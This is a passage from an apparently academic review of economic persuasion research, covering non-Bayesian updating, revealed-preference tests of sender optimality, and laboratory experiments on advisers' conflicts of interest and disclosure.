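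A second tool of the theory, merging messages that lead to the same action, fails more easily. De Clippel and Zhang showed that with three or more states and a one-to-one distortion of beliefs, merging is always safe only if the distortion maps straight lines to straight lines. Grether's rule does this if and only if a = 1, whatever the value of b. *Inertial Updating* (2023) similarly finds that distorting the prior leaves the form of the best signal unchanged, while distorting the likelihood can change it. The urn game has only two states, so merging is safe there if the receiver's belief rises with the Bayesian posterior. Even where merging fails, the sender never needs more messages than there are states.

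Conservative updating by the receiver never helps a sender who wants the same action in every state, and it can hurt him. In the urn game, a receiver who moves three quarters of the way from the prior to the correct posterior will follow a red message only if it is sent for at most 40 per cent of blue balls, and the sender earns $1.20. If she moves less than a quarter of the way, no signal can persuade her.

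When the sender's preferences depend on the state, he can instead do better with a conservative receiver than with a Bayesian one. In de Clippel and Zhang's example, an employee, Abe, gathers information for a manager who may give a new project to him, to his colleague Bob, or to nobody. She prefers Bob if she becomes very confident that the project is good. A conservative manager needs stronger evidence to become that confident, so Abe can reveal more without losing the project, and his expected payoff rises from 0.25 with a Bayesian manager to 0.30. In general, no two updating rules with one-to-one distortions, including Bayes' rule, can be ranked for the sender across all persuasion problems.

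The method also works when the sender does not know which rule the receiver uses. He averages his payoff over the rules he thinks possible and concavifies the average, much as he would against receivers with different personal thresholds. If he knows only that her belief may be off by up to some margin and wants to be safe, he aims for a posterior that far above the threshold. With a margin of 0.07 he would aim for 0.57, which Fréchette and colleagues found to be the best reply to their receivers.

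De Clippel and Zhang allow the sender one experiment. This does not restrict him when the players are Bayesian, because one experiment can then achieve whatever several can. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) adds a second step, and *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) also studies information that arrives in sequence. If the receiver with b = 1/2 in the urn game applies her rule afresh at each step, an experiment that reveals nothing still raises her odds on red from 0.50 to 0.71, because she discounts the prior. The sender can then report 84 per cent of blue balls as red in a second experiment, compared with 71 per cent when he has only one, and he earns $1.79.

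A sender who can choose from only a few signal structures cannot always achieve the payoff given by concavification. Ball and Espin-Sanchez's model suits this case because it does not rely on concavification, and it also allows for non-Bayesian receivers.

### Which data separate the models

The models differ most clearly in what they predict about a single person.

| Explanation | A receiver's guesses at one posterior | Same posterior, different prior | Her stated beliefs | The sender's signal |
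|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | vary | no change | right on average | more truthful than the textbook, with mistakes |
| Biased updating | always the same | switching point moves | wrong | more or less truthful, depending on b/a |
| Personal threshold | always the same | no change | right | often more truthful, if thresholds vary |
| Commitment blindness | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction | the same before and after he sees the ball |

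Random error and personal thresholds both produce a gradual average response, so only repeated guesses by the same receiver can distinguish them. Suppose a receiver with λ = 1.68 sees ten red messages with a posterior of 2/3 and ten blue messages that prove the ball is blue. All 20 of her guesses would fit a fixed threshold only about 4 per cent of the time. In Fréchette and colleagues' treatment with two messages, 46 per cent of receivers made guesses that all fit one. The comparison is rough because the real signals varied and clearer signals make consistency easier, but a common error rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The other receivers made some guesses that did not fit a fixed threshold, which rules out a pure threshold model.

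Biased updating is harder to distinguish from a personal threshold, because the two predict the same behavior in a game with one prior and two states. In the urn game, a receiver with a = 1 and b = 1/2 behaves exactly like a Bayesian who needs a posterior of only 0.41. Her switching point would be 0.33 if the prior were 0.2, and 0.45 if it were 0.4, while a fixed threshold would not change. Fixed thresholds alone therefore cannot explain why Tang and Ho's two groups, who had those priors, guessed differently at the same posteriors.

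Asking receivers what they believe is more direct. Geng and Guan kept the payoffs and the accuracy of the tests the same whether chance or the persuader set the probability of the good state, so these can't explain a difference in beliefs between the two settings. Their receivers' stated beliefs showed consistent errors, which neither purely random error nor a demand for extra proof predicts.

Changing the stakes would also help distinguish the models. Doubling the prize in the urn game should raise the rate at which a logit receiver guesses red at a posterior of 2/3 from 75 to 90 per cent, but it should not affect receivers with a fixed threshold or a fixed bias.

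For senders, the gap between the verifiable and unverifiable rules is weaker evidence of commitment blindness than it looks, because careless senders could produce it without any confusion about commitment. If senders set their sliders at random, with every position equally likely, their average φB would be 0.26 under the unverifiable rule with two messages. It would be 0.69 under the verifiable rule, because the red and blue messages prove the colour whenever they appear. This gap of 0.43 is as large as the one Fréchette and colleagues observed in their main treatments.

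Carelessness cannot explain how consistently individual senders behaved. Commitment-blind senders kept to one signal before and after they saw the ball, and most senders stayed in the same group, whereas random senders would drift between groups from round to round.

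## When the sender's preferences are unknown

In nearly all the experiments so far, both the experimenter and the receiver knew what the sender was paid. Without that knowledge, an analyst has to infer the sender's preferences from what receivers do, and a receiver has to guess the sender's motives.

### Working backwards from choices

Mensch assumes an analyst who knows the prior and the receiver's payoffs, and who sees how often the receiver takes each action in each state. The analyst does not know the sender's preferences and does not need to see any messages.

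These frequencies give a posterior for each action. Suppose receivers in the urn game guess red for every red ball and half of the blue ones. Half the balls they call red are then red, so the posterior revealed by a guess of red is 1/2. All the balls they call blue are blue, so the posterior revealed by a guess of blue is 0.

Under Mensch's condition, each of the receiver's actions must be optimal at its revealed posterior. If only 40 per cent of the balls she called red were red, she would have earned more by calling those balls blue, so her choices could not be optimal under any signal.

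The condition on the sender assumes that he provides information only when he strictly gains from it, which rules out senders who are indifferent among all actions. A sender who chooses an informative signal must then do better than he would by leaving the receiver at the prior.

The analyst then looks for a rearrangement, meaning another signal that leads to each action as often in each state as the original does but sometimes leaves the receiver at the prior. The sender would earn the same from both signals whatever his preferences, because his payoff depends only on the action and the state. But the rearrangement cannot be optimal, since he could gain by persuading the receiver when she is still at the prior. The original signal therefore cannot be optimal either.

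Mensch also proved the converse, that if the data meet the condition on the receiver and no such rearrangement exists, some sender preferences make the observed choices optimal. A computer can check this with linear inequalities, because the only beliefs that matter are the prior and the corner points of the regions where each action is best. In the urn game, the corner points are 0, 1/2 and 1.

This test is lenient in a single game. For an informative signal in the urn game, it rejects only if receivers sometimes call a red ball blue. If a tenth of the balls they call blue are red, for instance, the analyst can split the blue guesses into 70 per cent at a posterior of 0 and 30 per cent at the prior of 1/3, and receivers would still guess blue at both.

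Observing the same people with different sets of actions makes the test stricter. In one of Mensch's examples, a receiver can bet on either of two equally likely states or take a safe option. With all three actions available, she bets even when her evidence is fairly weak. With only the safe option and one of the bets, she acts as if she knew the state. Her choices pass the test for each set separately but fail it when the two sets are combined. If the analyst swaps the strong and weak evidence between the sets, the average frequency of each action in each state stays the same, but the receiver now sometimes takes the safe option when her belief equals the prior.

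### A sender who cares only about the action

If the analyst assumes that the sender cares only about the action, as in the urn game, the rearrangement only has to preserve the overall frequency of each action. More rearrangements then qualify, so more data sets fail the test.

Suppose an urn holds six red and 12 blue balls, and a signal produces posteriors of 0 and 0.6 that a ball is red. Receivers call ten balls red, of which six are red and four are blue, and they call the other eight blue. The analyst can replace this with ten red guesses at a posterior of 0.5, which use five red balls and five blue ones. One red ball and seven blue ones remain for the eight blue guesses. Grouping the red ball with two of the blue ones gives the same mixture as the whole urn, so a receiver who learns that a ball is from that group is still at the prior.

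Receivers guess red as often as before, but for three of the 18 balls their belief is now at the prior. The sender could use his best signal on those three and win two of them. He would then win 12 times out of 18, the same two thirds as with the sender-optimal signal, so the original signal was not optimal.

| Revealed posteriors (blue guess, red guess) | Share of red guesses | Share of cases that can move to the prior | Sender with any preferences | Sender who cares only about the action |
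|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 | 2/3 | none | passes | passes |
| 0 and 0.6 | 5/9 | 1/6 | passes | fails |
| 0 and 1 (full information) | 1/3 | 1/2 | passes | fails |
| 1/3, no red guesses (no information) | 0 | already there | passes | passes |

When the posteriors are 0 and 0.5, neither can change. The receiver guesses red only if the posterior is at least 0.5, so the red guesses already use up every red ball, and the posterior for blue guesses must stay at 0.

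A sender who cares only about which of two actions the receiver takes wants red, wants blue, or is indifferent. The stricter test therefore accepts informative data from the urn game only if receivers guess red exactly two thirds of the time. An analyst who knew that the sender wanted red would require the same.

Knowing the sender's payoffs matters more for telling mistakes from preferences. Posteriors of 0 and 0.6 are optimal for a sender who minds only when the receiver calls a red ball blue, and full information is optimal for one who wants the receiver to be right. Under the verifiable rule, the commitment-blind senders in the urn experiment would therefore look as if they wanted the receiver to be right, and under the unverifiable rule, as if they wanted guesses of blue. Fréchette and colleagues could call both behaviors mistakes because they had paid these senders for guesses of red.

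### What the test misses when receivers err

Mensch's test assesses the sender using the receivers' choices, so receivers' errors can make the data fail the test even when the sender behaves optimally. Suppose the sender uses the sender-optimal signal but receivers follow only 80 per cent of the red messages. Then one in seven of the balls they call blue is red, and the data fail even the lenient version of the test.

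Receivers' errors can also make a sender's poor choice look optimal. If a sender reveals everything, but receivers guess red after half of the blue messages, they guess red for every red ball and half the blue balls. The revealed posteriors are then 0 and 0.5, and the data pass both versions of the test. Real receivers seldom err so often when a message is conclusive, but choices alone cannot show whether receivers made mistakes or the sender chose an optimal signal.

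The condition on the receiver can be met despite these errors because it depends only on her average success with each action. She can ignore a fifth of the persuasive messages and still meet it.

In the laboratory, the analyst can usually see the signals and apply the sender's condition to them directly. This keeps receivers' errors out of the data, but the theory still assumes that a receiver at the threshold does what the sender wants. In Nguyen's five-card game, the strategy that earned the most against real receivers would fail the stricter test, because a quarter of all cases could move to the prior.

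Sampling noise is a further problem, since receivers who guess red 64 per cent of the time and those who do so 30 per cent of the time both fail the stricter test. An analyst could instead report the share of cases that can move to the prior, which is 4 per cent for the 64 per cent group and 55 per cent for the 30 per cent group. Mensch notes that experimenters who collect this kind of data have dealt with noise by adding logit errors to the choice probabilities.

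Outside the laboratory, the analyst would also need to know the true state, the priors and the receivers' preferences, and to see many decisions by similar people. Mensch suggests news websites as a possible source of data, because they can record which readers click on which stories. The opposite case, in which the analyst knows the sender's preferences but not the receiver's, is an open problem.

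### What the receiver gains from knowing the sender's pay

A Bayesian receiver who knows the signal the sender has committed to needs to know his pay only if she cares how he fares. If he can change the signal in private, or never announced one, she has to infer it from his interests. She can learn from his pay which way he would like to mislead her, but she needs to know the signal to work out how often he does.

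Advisers do not commit to a reporting rule in the experiments that vary what receivers know about the advisers' pay. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had advisers help others estimate the value of coins in a jar. According to Cain's doctoral dissertation, which reports the experiment in full, 147 students took part. The advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30, while the receivers saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away.

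Receivers estimated how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average, and earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the receiver's estimate was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. In half of the groups with this conflict of interest, receivers saw a note about it in large type under the advice.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, receiver not told | Adviser paid for high estimates, receiver told |
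|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error in the estimate | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Receiver's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice more exaggerated and the estimates less accurate. The fall in receivers' pay was borderline significant (p = 0.052). One flaw in the coin task is that people tended to undervalue the jars, so moderate exaggeration pushed their estimates towards the truth.

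A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this by using the sale prices of four houses, which advisers could estimate fairly well from recent sales and tax records. Each receiver kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers had to write the disclosure by hand. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested $236,000 when receivers did not know about their pay and $255,000 when they did.

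Receivers who knew how their advisers were paid discounted the advice more than twice as much as those who did not, but still too little. Their estimates were no lower than the other group's, and they earned 87 cents a house instead of $1.37. When advisers were paid for accuracy, receivers earned $1.86 with or without disclosure.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate more after disclosing their interests because they expect receivers to discount the advice, and because deceiving a warned receiver seems more acceptable. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* tested both explanations. Advisers did not expect receivers to react drastically to disclosure, and they did not find deception more acceptable after it. Deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure.

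### When the receiver knows that the adviser may be biased

Receivers in the coin and house experiments who were not told about the conflict of interest had no particular reason to suspect one. In *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts*, Chung and Harbaugh (2019) studied receivers who knew the odds that their adviser was biased. They found that disclosure helped.

In their game, one of two projects, A and B, paid the receiver $10 and the other paid nothing. Only the adviser knew which was which, and he recommended one. The receiver could follow the recommendation or take an outside option worth a random amount between $0 and $10, which left the adviser with nothing. In one version the adviser earned $8 from either project, and in another he earned $10 from A and $5 from B. In a third, each adviser was equally likely to have either pay scheme, and the receiver did not know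 which he had.

To earn as much as possible, a receiver should accept a recommendation that is right 70 per cent of the time whenever the outside option is worth less than $7. Her acceptance rate should therefore equal the chance that the recommendation is right. The table compares her acceptance rate with that chance, based on how often Chung and Harbaugh's advisers lied in the last five of ten rounds.

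| Adviser's pay | Recommendation of A is right | Receivers accept A | Recommendation of B is right | Receivers accept B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for A and B | 89% | 81% | 90% | 76% |
| Higher for A, and receiver knows | 68% | 45% | 82% | 77% |
| Either scheme, and receiver does not know which | 65% | 52% | 65% | 72% |

Both kinds of adviser lied more when receivers did not know their pay. Those who earned more from A recommended it 56 per cent of the time when B was better, compared with 41 per cent when receivers knew their pay. Those who earned the same from both had no direct reason to lie, but a recommendation of A now looked suspicious. When A was better, they recommended B 51 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. Receivers did not recognise this and trusted recommendations of B too much.

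If receivers had known each adviser's pay, an equal mix of the two kinds of adviser would have given the right recommendation about 81 per cent of the time. The figure was 65 per cent when receivers did not know. All 80 participants played the versions in the same order, so experience may account for part of the difference.

The form of the advice may explain why disclosure helped here and hurt in the house experiment. An adviser who names a price can exaggerate by any amount, so the receiver has to decide how much to subtract. When the adviser can only recommend A or B, the choice is just whether to lie or tell the truth, and a suspicious receiver can always take the outside option.

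### Knowing the interest but not the signal

Receivers may also know exactly what the sender wants and still fail to predict what he will do. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested this with a game in which a researcher chooses where to run a trial. Each of two bins holds 50 balls, either all red or all blue with equal chance. A project is worth one point for every red ball in the two bins. The researcher picks a bin, and both he and an evaluator see its colour. The evaluator then rejects the project or approves it at a cost of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher earns 100 points if the evaluator approves.

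If the researcher picks a bin at random, a red bin implies an average value of 75 points and a blue one implies 25. In half of the rounds, he first sees one bin's colour in private. He should show that bin if it is red and the other bin if it is blue. A blue bin then proves that both are blue, so the project is worth nothing, and a red bin implies an average value of only 67 points. The private look should therefore change an evaluator's decision in two cases, after a blue bin when approval costs 10 points and after a red bin when it costs 70.

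The researchers mostly behaved as predicted, following the best strategy 84 per cent of the time. A third of them always followed it. Evaluators facing human researchers had to infer this strategy from the researchers' interests. To find out whether they could, Degan and colleagues ran another session in which a program played the researcher and the evaluators knew its strategy. The table shows how often evaluators approved.

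| Case | Researcher's private look | Predicted | Human researcher | Program with known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 10, blue bin | no | 100% | 60% | 88% |
| Cost 10, blue bin | yes | 0% | 43% | 37% |
| Cost 70, red bin | no | 100% | 51% | 65% |
| Cost 70, red bin | yes | 0% | 46% | 46% |

With human researchers, the private look made no significant difference in either case. With the program it did, which suggests that evaluators reason better when they know the strategy. But approval rates after a private look were almost the same in both sessions. The drop was larger with the program mainly because approval rates without a private look were higher, and the strategy should not matter there. The program session also had only 18 evaluators, none of whom were in the human session. It is therefore weak evidence that knowing the strategy helps. Knowing it is also not enough to prevent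 mistakes, since 37 per cent of the evaluators' decisions after a proof of two blue bins still gave up ten points.

With human researchers, approving after a blue bin was not a mistake. The researchers departed from the best strategy 16 per cent of the time, so a blue bin implied an average value of about 12 points, slightly more than the cost of 10. After a red bin at a cost of 70, approval lost only about one point on average. The evaluators therefore lost little by departing from the prediction, but their departures mattered a great deal to the researchers.

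When approval costs 70, a sceptical evaluator would never approve a project after the researcher has looked privately, so the researcher would do better if he could commit not to look. The private look should cut his approval rate from 50 per cent to zero, but with the human evaluators' choices the rate rose from 29 to 34 per cent. At a cost of 10, it should have fallen from 100 to 75 per cent but stayed at about 75. Evaluators gained from the private look at the two lower costs, because they learned something from the researcher's choice of bin, but lost from it at the highest.
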